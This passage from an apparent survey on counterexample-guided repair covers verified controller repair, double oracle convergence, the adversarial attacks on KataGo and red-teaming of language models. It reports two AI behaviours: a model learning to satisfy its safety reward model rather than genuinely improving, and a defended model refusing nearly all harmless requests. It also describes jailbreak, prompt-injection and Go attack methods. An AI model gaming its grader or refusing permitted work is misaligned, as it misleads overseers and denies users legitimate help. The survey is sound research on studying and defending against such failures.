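The barrier discourages changes that bring protected starts close to failure, but its penalty is averaged over all of those starts, so a single failure may barely lower the score. In one experiment, the protected regions initially contained 14,100 sampled starts and λ was 1, so a penalty of −1,000 for one start lowered the score by only about 0.07, which a larger gain in the failing region would outweigh. ISAR therefore also rejects any change that makes even one sampled protected start fail. Once it has repaired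 a region, it protects that region too.

Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on two small neural policies. One steers an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The other drives a car out of a valley within 110 steps, which requires backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The researchers ran the same random search with and without protection.

| Task | Protection | Verified regions lost | Failing regions repaired |
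|---|---|---:|---:|
| Underwater vehicle | None | 9 of 141 (6.4%) | 730 of 896 (81.4%) |
| Underwater vehicle | ISAR | 0 of 141 | 730 of 896 (81.4%) |
| Mountain car | None | 29 of 366 (7.9%) | 189 of 523 (36.1%) |
| Mountain car | ISAR | 0 of 366 | 123 of 523 (23.5%) |

A "lost" region is one that the verifier can no longer prove safe. Sampling found no failures in the underwater vehicle's nine lost regions, but the published totals imply that at least 18 of the car's 29 contained one. Protection did not reduce the number of repairs on the easier task, but reduced it by about a third on the harder one. Gradient ascent, tried in place of the random search, repaired nothing on either task because every step it tried broke a protected start.

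*Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) compared ISAR with several established repair methods, which lost far more of the verified regions on the mountain car. One was STLGym, which continues reinforcement learning with a reward based on the formal specification. Its best run repaired 23.9 per cent of the failing regions, about as many as ISAR, but lost 89.1 per cent of the verified ones. Two imitation methods lost 89.1 and 91.3 per cent of the verified regions and repaired less than 7 per cent of the failing ones. They had little to learn from, because the planner that supplied their demonstrations could solve only 2 of 8,173 failing starts. On the underwater vehicle, the imitation methods lost no verified regions, but reinforcement learning lost some, mostly those furthest from the failing starts it had trained on.

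ISAR's protection also has gaps. It tests each protected region at 100 sampled starts and calls the verifier only before and after the whole repair, so a protected region could still fail the final check. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this but never saw it happen. ISAR also does not protect regions that the verifier cannot prove safe, even if sampling finds no failure in them. The mountain car had 11 such regions, and judging by the totals, 10 of them contained a failure after the repair.

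### Why never losing a region does not guarantee an end

If the protection were perfect, the number of working regions could never fall, and every successful repair would raise it by at least one. The underwater vehicle started with 896 failing regions, so there could be at most 896 successful repairs, but there is no limit on unsuccessful attempts. ISAR's main loop runs until no failing region is left, so a single region that it cannot repair keeps it running forever. Lu and colleagues suggest stopping when few or no further regions get repaired, which they take as a sign that the weights have converged. On the mountain car, 410 of 900 regions were still failing at the end.

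A loop can stall even when the remaining failures are repairable. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ. It works in region A if θ is between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4, and in region B only if θ is between 3 and 4. Moving θ from 0.5 to 3.5 would fix B without breaking A. But every value between 1 and 3 breaks A, and ISAR's random changes have a standard deviation of 0.01. The search would have to cross that gap in one jump of 200 standard deviations, which will practically never happen.

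Protection can also block an improvement when no policy works everywhere. If one setting handles only region A and another handles only B and C, a loop that starts with A can never switch to the second setting, even though it handles more regions. This cannot happen if some policy handles every region, because switching to that policy loses nothing. The loop would then finish for the same reason CEGIS does, provided there are finitely many candidates and the learner always finds a consistent one. Random search over a network's weights is not guaranteed to find one, so the loop may not finish.

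### Retraining with a verifier in the loop

A looser rule accepts a repair that loses some verified regions if it gains more. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, repair policies in the form of decision trees, which compare the state with a series of thresholds and assign one action to each resulting block of states. For their version of the mountain car, they divide the starting positions into 16,384 regions and accept a retrained tree only if the verifier's proof succeeds for more of them. That number can rise at most 16,384 times, but the rule doesn't limit the number of rejected trees, so they stop after five rounds.

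Half of the training episodes begin in regions that the verifier could not prove safe. At the start, it could prove an average of 55.7 per cent of the regions safe. Within five rounds, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal from every starting position. This success rate is not comparable with those in the ISAR experiments, where the task had a shorter time limit and a wide range of starting speeds.

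The same loop succeeded in 46 of 60 runs when it ignored the counterexamples and started every episode from the usual positions. Most of the success therefore came from further training combined with the verifier rejecting bad candidates, and the counterexamples added a smaller improvement.

The results were weaker on CartPole, where the policy must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The verifier initially proved an average of 63.8 safe steps, and the loop raised this to at least 92.7, but no run reached the required 200. In 40 of 48 runs, the verifier ran out of memory. The acceptance rule for this task accepted a new tree even if it was verified for only as many steps as the old one, so without the limit of 11 rounds the loop could have switched forever between trees that tied. The average score also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with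 Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* tries to limit such losses by keeping the earlier controller as an anchor while it trains a new one for verification.

One CartPole tree that König and colleagues checked had a near-perfect average score but failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A test with 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have missed these failures.

The termination theorem mentioned earlier, from *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, covers a repair procedure called ReachECO. The policy must divide the states into finitely many cells and assign each cell one of finitely many actions. The verifier computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could reach. If that set touches an unsafe state, the loop searches for a safer action in the cell the system has just left. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for a safe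 plan two steps long, then three, and so on. Each action or plan it finds becomes a constraint on the policy, and a solver chooses one action per cell to satisfy all the constraints. The verifier then recomputes the reachable states from the earliest step that the patch affects, so it would detect that the kart now arrives too fast at the second bend.

The proof is again a counting argument, since each new constraint rules out the current policy. When constraints conflict, the loop may drop an old one, but only in favour of one that applies from the start of an episode, and it never drops constraints of that kind. The loop therefore ends with either a certified policy or the answer "unknown". A safe policy may still exist when the answer is "unknown", because the verifier overestimates the reachable states.

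In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five policies in about 19 seconds each and proved that they would never hit the car in front. After another 200,000 steps of training with STLGym, none of the policies avoided every collision in simulation. In a second task, a policy that steered a car around two obstacles had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not certify it until ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells, which took 42 seconds. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, since simulated runs almost never entered several of the repaired areas.

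The third task, docking with a target, took more than 850 steps, and ReachECO certified all three policies. One needed no changes, while the least safe needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total, and took just over an hour. All three tasks have only a few state variables, and the computation needed for verification and for finding safe plans grows quickly as that number rises.

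## Go programs trained against successive attackers

In a two-player game, the opponent can look for a new way to win after every repair to the policy, whereas a road does not change when an engineer repairs a driving policy. A counterexample in such a game is a whole strategy that beats the current policy. In the fix loop, the defender acts as the learner and the attacker acts as the checker.

Such a loop can oscillate, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the defender always plays rock. The attacker finds paper, so the defender switches to scissors. The attacker then finds rock, and the defender switches to paper. When the attacker finds scissors, the defender's third repair returns it to its original policy of rock, which still loses to paper.

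Storing the old counterexamples does not solve the problem by itself. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another move, so a CEGIS learner that had stored all three as counterexamples would report that no correct candidate exists. The defender has to mix its moves. If it plays each one a third of the time, its average score is zero whatever the opponent does. It still loses a third of its games, so it meets only a weaker specification about the average score.

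### Keeping every strategy and playing the best mixture

The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, finds such mixtures. It keeps a list of strategies for each player and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small game in which the players may use only the strategies on their lists. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures from which neither player can gain by switching alone.
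2. For each player, find the best response to the other player's mixture among all the strategies in the full game.
3. If neither best response improves on the current mixtures, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the lists.

Suppose both lists start with only rock. The best response to rock is paper, so both lists become rock and paper. In this smaller game both players should always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. The lists now contain all three moves, and at equilibrium each player plays each move one third of the time. No move improves on this, so the loop stops in its third round.

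In the second round the equilibrium gave rock no weight, but rock stayed on the lists. If the loop had discarded rock, the players would have moved on to scissors and then back to rock, as before.

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives the short proof that the loop stops in every finite game. If both best responses are already on the lists, neither can improve on the equilibrium and the loop stops, so every round except the last adds at least one new strategy. With a strategies for one player and b for the other, the loop takes at most a + b − 1 rounds. For rock-paper-scissors that limit is five. A strategy for Go specifies a move for each of about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the number of possible strategies makes the limit too large to be useful in practice.

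### Strategies that vary continuously

*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extends the guarantee to games where each strategy is a list of real numbers from a closed, bounded set and the score varies continuously with both players' choices. For any tolerance ε above zero, the loop stops after finitely many rounds with an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, but with ε = 0 it may run forever.

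One of their test games has the score

u(x, y) = 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y,

where x and y each lie between −1 and 1. One player chooses x to make the score high, and the other chooses y to make it low. At equilibrium, the first player picks x = 0.2, the second picks y = 1 with probability 0.78 and y = −1 otherwise, and the average score is −0.48. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, the first four rounds go as follows. The lower bound is the score that the first player's mixture guarantees, and the upper bound is the most that the second player's mixture allows.

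| Round | First player's mixture | Second player's mixture | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | x = 0 | y = 1 | −1.000 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | x = 0.75 | y = 1 | −5.375 | 0.125 | 5.500 |
| 3 | 0 (73%), 0.75 (27%) | 1 (85%), −1 (15%) | −0.700 | −0.419 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0 (47%), 0.375 (53%) | 1 (77.5%), −1 (22.5%) | −0.550 | −0.480 | 0.070 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the loop would stop at round 4. The gap grew almost fivefold in round 2 because x = 0.75 is the best reply to y = 1 but does very badly against y = −1. Adam and colleagues point out that the gap tends to zero but may grow in some rounds, so an increase in one round does not mean the loop is failing.

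When several best responses tie, the loop may choose a different one each time, so the mixtures may keep moving between equilibria and never settle. Every limit they repeatedly approach is still an equilibrium, so the loop's guarantee can converge even if its mixtures do not.

### Games that need exponentially many rounds

Zhang and Sandholm show that the number of rounds can be very large even in a game with a short description and a simple solution. In one of their games, each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and the other player loses the same amount. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

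If both players start at 0, the best response is 1, because winning by exactly one counts double. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on up to the highest number allowed. No old failure returns and every answer is a best response, but each round raises the highest number reached by only one. If the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, a game with k digits takes only about k states to describe but has 2ᵏ numbers. With 20 digits and a start at 0, the loop needs more than a million rounds to reach the top.

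These are worst cases. In practice, according to Zhang and Sandholm, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough to reach strong play in games far too large to enumerate. Those results come from policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a variant that uses reinforcement learning to train a network as each best response. Researchers have used such methods for StarCraft and a version of the board game Stratego.

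The theorems do not cover best responses found by training. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) extends the continuous result to any number of players, but explicitly assumes that each player solves the best-response problem "to global optimality". Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, so a trained attacker is only a falsifier. If training never found scissors, the loop for rock-paper-scissors would stop after two rounds and wrongly return "always play paper" as an equilibrium.

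### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The most thorough test of a loop of this kind on a strong program comes from Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and a connected group comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point beside it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when the experiments began, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", and about 64 are enough for superhuman play. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but only with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

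Wang, Gleave and colleagues nevertheless describe a reliable way to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the weights. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows the resulting cyclic attack, in which the attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then encircles and captures the ring while KataGo still estimates that it is winning.

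The attacker won 97 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72 per cent when KataGo used ten million. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a fault rather than by playing well.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the fault. They chose Go because it looked like an easy case. The program is already far stronger than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and beginners quickly learn to defend against the attack. Go also has a perfect strategy that needs no randomness, since the players move in turn and see the whole board, so it avoids the problem in rock-paper-scissors that no single policy is safe.

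Losing a game of Go does not prove that a program has a fault, because a stronger player would also beat it. Tseng and colleagues therefore ask whether the program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computation an attacker needs to learn to beat it, and how quickly extra search removes the failures. Training an attacker that wins half its games against the defender never has to take more computation than training the defender did, because a copy of the defender would win half. The minimum is unknowable in practice, since a training method that needs less computation might always exist, so each successful attack gives only an upper bound.

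### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The loop began with a KataGo network from June 2022 and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the researchers first trained the defender against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off. They then trained the attacker against the new defender, which searched very little at first and searched more as the attacker improved. They stopped training each attacker when it won most games at a chosen level of search or used up its computing budget.

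The defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attack games supplied only about 10 per cent of the training data, because the network learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only one side's in a game against the attacker. That share worked best in trial runs. Too many attack games greatly reduced the defender's ordinary strength, and too few slowed its learning of the defence.

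With 256 search visits, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it trained on. It rarely reached 100 per cent, even though the attacker played a strategy that any amateur could beat. With very little search, the defenders stayed vulnerable throughout.

After the ninth defence, Tseng and colleagues trained one more attacker from the same line and two new attackers that never played against the intermediate defenders. The first new attacker started from an early version of the original attacker, before it had learned the cyclic attack. It leaves many of its stones in "atari", where the opponent could capture them on the next move. The second started from the finished original attacker and stalls by passing in its first few turns.

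| Attacker | Training compute, relative to the defender's | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final attacker of the loop | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Final attacker of the loop | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Fresh atari attacker | under 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Fresh atari attacker | under 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Fresh stalling attacker | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| Fresh stalling attacker | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |

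The defence helped somewhat. The original attacker had beaten the undefended network in 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and neither fresh attacker came close to that rate against the ninth defender. But both fresh attackers won easily at 512 visits, which is already well above the number needed for superhuman play. The atari attacker also needed less training to start winning at 256 visits than the original attacker had needed against the undefended network.

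The low win rates at 4,096 visits do not show that the defender is safe at that level, since the loop's final attacker, which had trained only against defenders using 512 visits or fewer, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The fresh attackers had stopped improving, but this is also weak evidence of safety, because the original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search.

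A single setting can also change the result. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, explains that a default setting prevents KataGo from winning by passing immediately after the stalling attacker passes. Changing that setting defeats the stalling attacker, but the researchers expect they would then have found a different attacker.

Training against attackers made the program weaker in ordinary play. The ninth defender lost 66 per cent of its games against the undefended network it started from, with 4,096 visits each.

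### The cost of finding the next attack

Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Every attack took at least 238 GPU-days, while some defences took 8 to 12.

The factor of 18 compares the additional training on each side once a strong Go program already exists. It doesn't conflict with the finding that a fresh attacker could succeed with under 5 per cent of the defender's compute, because that percentage is of all the compute that went into the ninth defender, about 28,300 GPU-days. KataGo's original training accounts for 21,681 of those, and most of the rest went into the attackers that the defender trained against.

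Removing a known attack takes little compute, which favours the defender. But the defender must also spend compute finding attacks until none are left, while an outside attacker needs only one that works. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers.

The compute required also affected how well the defenders were tested. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against defenders that used 16 or more visits, and the researchers cut some of these runs short to save compute. A loop that stopped at the first failed attack would have ended at round 5 with a defender that could still be beaten. The final attacker beat the defenders from all nine rounds, including those three, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier attackers had probably converged on the first strategy that partly worked.

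### New variants of one weakness

The loop did not oscillate, since later defenders, given at least 16 visits, usually beat all the earlier attackers as well as the latest one. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the research group's own account, likewise reports that each defender was robust to every attacker so far, including the original, but not to new ones.

Training on old games probably helped to prevent this. The defender trained on a sliding window of recent games that was large enough to hold the games from all earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues did not plan this, but they think it contributed to the result. The loop thus kept its counterexamples, and although nothing forced the defender to keep winning against them, in practice it mostly did.

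Later attackers also tended to beat earlier defenders. The attackers' training window was too short to retain data from previous rounds, so their strategies seem to have transferred to the older defenders. Because each side's newest version beat the other side's older ones, the results look much more like a game in which the higher number wins than like rock-paper-scissors. The loop was making progress, but nobody knows how many more rounds it needed.

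All the attackers in the loop used some form of the cyclic attack. In the second round, the attacker built a very large group inside the ring. In rounds 4 to 6, it staked out territory first and let the defender cut off a small group at the edge. The seventh and eighth attackers built inner groups around kos, positions in which the players could keep recapturing a single stone if the rules allowed it. The final attacker favoured a small diamond of four stones. To a human, these are all the same trick with the same defence, which is to capture the inner group before the ring is captured. The defenders learned to handle each version without learning what the versions have in common.

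The weaknesses were probably there from the start, rather than created by the repairs. The final attacker beat all the earlier defenders, but if each repair had created a new weakness, the latest attack should have failed against defenders from before that repair. Each round probably fixed one weakness and made the next worth finding. This is more hopeful than a loop whose repairs cause new failures, since a fixed stock of weaknesses could eventually run out. Nine rounds do not show whether it was running out, and the attackers' win rates from different rounds are a poor guide because the attackers trained for different lengths of time.

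### KataGo's own training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun a simpler defence in December 2022. *Early adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes how he started about 0.1 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He wrote the first positions by hand and added more as online players found other versions of the attack, until the share reached a few tenths of a per cent. This method requires someone to recognise the weakness and construct examples of it, but needs no trained attacker during the loop.

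The later networks defended well against the original attacker, but new attackers then beat each generation of the program. Some of these new attackers were old ones that had been trained further.

| KataGo network | Time with the added positions | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| June 2022 | None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
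| December 2023 | 1 year | "Continuous" cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | "Continuous" cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | "Big" cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | "Big" cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness, in which the attacker arranges the board so that KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it, so a group that the attacker should have lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more deeply.

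In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous attacks to the training data. By May, the continuous attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker from May 2023 for another 293 GPU-days, producing the big attack, which uses a larger ring than the original. It also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, so this weakness, too, was older than the new training data.

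People can carry out some of these attacks without a computer's help during the game. *Positional adversarial training*, the website's page on this defence, includes games by Kellin Pelrine, a researcher on the project and Go expert. He needed more than 20 attempts to make the continuous attack work against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the big attack, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit.

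These results stop at May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing networks of a larger design that month, and Tseng and colleagues did not attack them. The former world champion Ke Jie has since said that deliberately foolish-looking play can beat the strongest programs, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), but that report gives no game records.

### Changing the network's design

One possible explanation for these failures was that a convolutional network, the type KataGo uses, could not represent a correct defence. Such a network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that it might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings.

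Tseng and colleagues tested the idea with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained one from scratch through self-play until it reached roughly top-human strength at 32,768 visits. An attacker they adapted to this network won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again with a cyclic attack. Even the original attacker, which had not trained against this network, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits.

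The adapted attacker took more total compute to train than the transformer, so this is not an example of a low-compute attack. It does show that convolution is not the sole cause of the vulnerability. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a hybrid of convolution and transformer designs against the cyclic attacker, and Tseng and colleagues summarise the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

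They suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same playing style and weaknesses, so neither side gains from building or attacking a ring. A much deeper transformer or another design might still solve the problem.

### Remedies that remain untested in Go

Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Finding attacks took most of the compute, so they propose ways to produce many different ones with less. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activations directly instead of searching for a sequence of moves that would disturb them.

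Reducing the compute needed for each attack would help less if the attacks were all alike. *GPT-Red* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, reports that its attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and that training them against several defenders at once made the attacks more varied. In the Go loop, each attacker trained against only one line of defenders and usually started from the previous attacker, which may have kept the search close to strategies already found.

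Another proposal is to replace ordinary self-play with a method like PSRO, or with DeepNash, which approximates an equilibrium and has mastered Stratego. A program trained this way might encounter the cyclic attack during training and learn to defend against it before any outsider finds it. In the nine-round loop, the defender played new games against only the latest attacker, although older games stayed in its data. Under PSRO, it would train against a weighted mixture of all the attackers so far, and the attackers would face a mixture of defenders.

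No test of these proposals in Go appears to have been published since January 2025. The nearest work is in other settings, such as *PoolFlip* (2025), which applies a method based on PSRO to a simulated cyber-defence game. Its defender trains against a pool of attackers, which is fixed in one version and grows in another as training produces new strategies. The method uses a formula to make the defender face the most difficult attackers most often. Because it doesn't solve for an equilibrium to set these frequencies, the double oracle proof would not apply even if every response were perfect.

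Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the defender keep changing during an attack. Their attackers all trained against a frozen copy, so they could spend thousands of games finding and refining a single exploit. A defender that updated itself during those games could fix the weakness before the attacker learned to exploit it reliably. This loop would have no final version to certify, and it would have to run for as long as the program was in use.

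## Red-teaming and retraining language models

Developers want a large language model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and to answer the rest. Red-teaming is the search for prompts on which the model gets this wrong. People first did this by hand, and developers now also train other language models to do it. The developers add the failures to the training data, retrain the model, and resume the search. As in Go, the checker is an attacker that can look for a new weakness after every repair.

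Most of this work concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that the model should ignore because its source has no authority to give it. A direct injection comes from a user and conflicts with the developer's instructions, while an indirect one is in something the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. For both attacks, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model fail.

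### Which conditions are missing

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions in Go, and current models accept far longer prompts. The set of inputs is finite but far too large to test exhaustively. Models also usually pick each token partly at random. A prompt that causes a failure once in 50 tries will probably pass a single test, so even one prompt needs many tests.

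The checker is always a falsifier, because a verifier would need an exact definition of a harmful answer and nobody has one. The loop instead uses a grader, usually another language model, whose judgement serves as the specification. The loop never repairs a failure the grader misses, and when the grader flags a good answer by mistake, training pushes the model away from correct behaviour.

Retraining only lowers an average error, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner satisfies old counterexamples either. No theorem rules out the loop returning to old failures, continually finding new ones, or stopping with a model that still fails.

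### Attack and retraining in rounds

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, automated the whole loop with two copies of a 65-billion-parameter model, one as the attacker and one as the target. They started from about 1,700 hand-written prompts and repeated these steps:

1. The attacker writes new prompts that resemble the ones that worked in the previous round.
2. The target answers them.
3. Two reward models, which are networks that imitate human ratings, score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
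4. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
5. The target trains on its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

Unlike the repairs in earlier sections, the last step trains the target mostly on attacks it already withstands. In a round with one answer per prompt, a prompt that defeats the target adds no training example, because there is no good answer to copy. Ge and colleagues partly made up for this in the first round by adding answers that the target gave after a safety reminder, and in the last round by sampling several answers to each prompt.

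The share of answers that the safety model rated as violations fell in every round on two fixed test sets:

| Prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The researchers' own test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| A public test set from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

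Violations on the researchers' own test set fell by 84.7 per cent over the four rounds. The gains were shrinking by the end, and the fourth round removed only about a twentieth of the remaining violations on the public set. The attacker's success rate rose slightly in the second round even though the target had improved, because the attacker had too.

Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because it had become hard to collect enough training data for another round. About one in ten of the attacker's prompts still worked. The researchers expected that further progress would need other attack methods or human red-teamers.

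The safety model that measured these results had also selected the training data. Human raters saw a smaller improvement. On the researchers' own test set, the share of answers in which the raters found violations fell by just over half, from 17.2 to 8.0 per cent. The target may have learned to produce answers that this particular safety model scores well. But the raters also found more violations than the safety model did in answers from ChatGPT, which was not part of this loop, so part of the gap may come from harms that the safety model generally fails to detect.

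A reward model's mistakes matter most when the target model shares them, because retraining then reinforces harmful answers that the reward model approves. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore repairs the reward model first and then uses it to retrain the target. To search for failures, another language model builds prompts from a fixed catalogue of components, favouring those that have worked before. A separate judge scores the target's answers during this search, and three human experts agreed with 96 per cent of its "unsafe" labels in a sample.

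The attacker's attempts exposed a weakness in a 1.7-billion-parameter model 63.5 per cent of the time before repair and 4.3 per cent of the time after one repair. The search and repair took about 13 hours on eight GPUs.

Liang and colleagues decided not to fix the remaining failures. They say these often involve ambiguous requests where people could disagree about what counts as harm, and that trying to remove them "typically forces a model to become overly cautious". They report no second repair, so this is a judgement rather than a measured result. The 4.3 per cent also depends on the attacker's catalogue, which covers single text prompts but not long conversations, images or tool use.

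### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. If the specification covers only harmful requests, the loop can stop at such a model and report success. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied a defence called LLM-LAT to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The defence removed nearly all harmful answers, but the share of 250 harmless test prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

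Developers therefore include harmless requests that look dangerous. The model, like the alarm in the first section, then has counterexamples of two kinds, requests it must refuse and requests it must answer. A good enough model can handle both correctly where the line between them is clear. Where graders disagree, no model can satisfy them all, and further rounds only replace one kind of error with the other.

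In *ARES*, the best evidence for Liang and colleagues' caution is an experiment that varied the training data. After repair with the full mixture, the model wrongly refused 10 per cent of harmless requests, up from 7 per cent. When they left out the harmless requests that look dangerous, wrongful refusals rose to 19 per cent, while the share of safe answers on one set of harmful prompts rose only from 97 to 99 per cent.

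### Games with a safe equilibrium

In a round-based loop, each side trains against a fixed opponent. Liu and colleagues instead train attacker and defender at the same time, using a single model for both roles. They prove that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, and the attacker scores the opposite. A refusal counts as safe and scores 0. At an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching strategies, no prompt reliably draws an unsafe answer. If one did, the attacker could send it every time and the defender would score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything.

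Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem is "not a guarantee of convergence". It describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one, and "safe" means safe in the grader's judgement. The proof also relies on a defender that refuses every prompt. The actual training discourages refusals of harmless prompts, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a rule that excludes any defender that refuses them, including the one the proof relies on. The proof would still work if some permitted defender were safe on every prompt, but the loop is run partly to find out whether such a defender exists.

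During training, the defender came to give harmless answers to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, but other attacks still worked. For the largest model trained, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts, fell from 74.2 to 37.2 per cent. An automated attacker that spreads its attempt over several turns of conversation succeeded on 33 of 50 harmful tasks, compared with 38 before training. The two sides had nearly converged, but only because the attacker used in training could no longer find the remaining failures.

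Training the attacker and defender together still did better than training one while the other stayed fixed. A defender trained on fixed attacks failed on 50.5 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30 per cent when the defender kept changing.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trains separate attacker and defender models, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks is not a safe defender. The attacker scores when the defender helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. The paper rejects a zero-sum game because the attacker could win it by getting the defender to produce gibberish. Training also penalizes each model for moving away from its starting version.

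They show that this game has exactly one equilibrium if each player can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. The defender then has a single best way to answer each prompt, regardless of which other prompts the attacker might send, so the players cannot cycle between strategies as they can in rock-paper-scissors. The argument does not cover a real network, because its weights affect many answers at once.

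Even this equilibrium leaves some chance of a harmful answer, which is tiny in clear cases but much larger in ambiguous ones. Suppose the defender has two possible answers to a prompt, one safe and one harmful, and the starting model gives each half the time. At equilibrium, the odds of the safe answer equal the judge's odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. Paulus and colleagues use β = 0.1, so the power is 10. If the judge prefers the safe answer 90 per cent of the time (odds of 9 to 1), the harmful answer appears about once in 3.5 billion tries. If the judge prefers it only 55 per cent of the time, the harmful answer appears about 12 per cent of the time.

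In practice, the method reduced attack success against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.6 to 8.5 per cent on WildJailbreak. When three established attack methods could adapt to the trained model, they succeeded in 7.2, 10.0 and 25.3 per cent of cases on another collection, HarmBench. The details of training made a large difference to the WildJailbreak result:

| Version of the training | Attack success on WildJailbreak |
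|---|---:|
| Full method | 8.5% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 16.6% |
| Judge scores answers singly instead of comparing pairs | 30.8% |
| Training answers come from the newest model only, without averaging recent versions | 49.5% |

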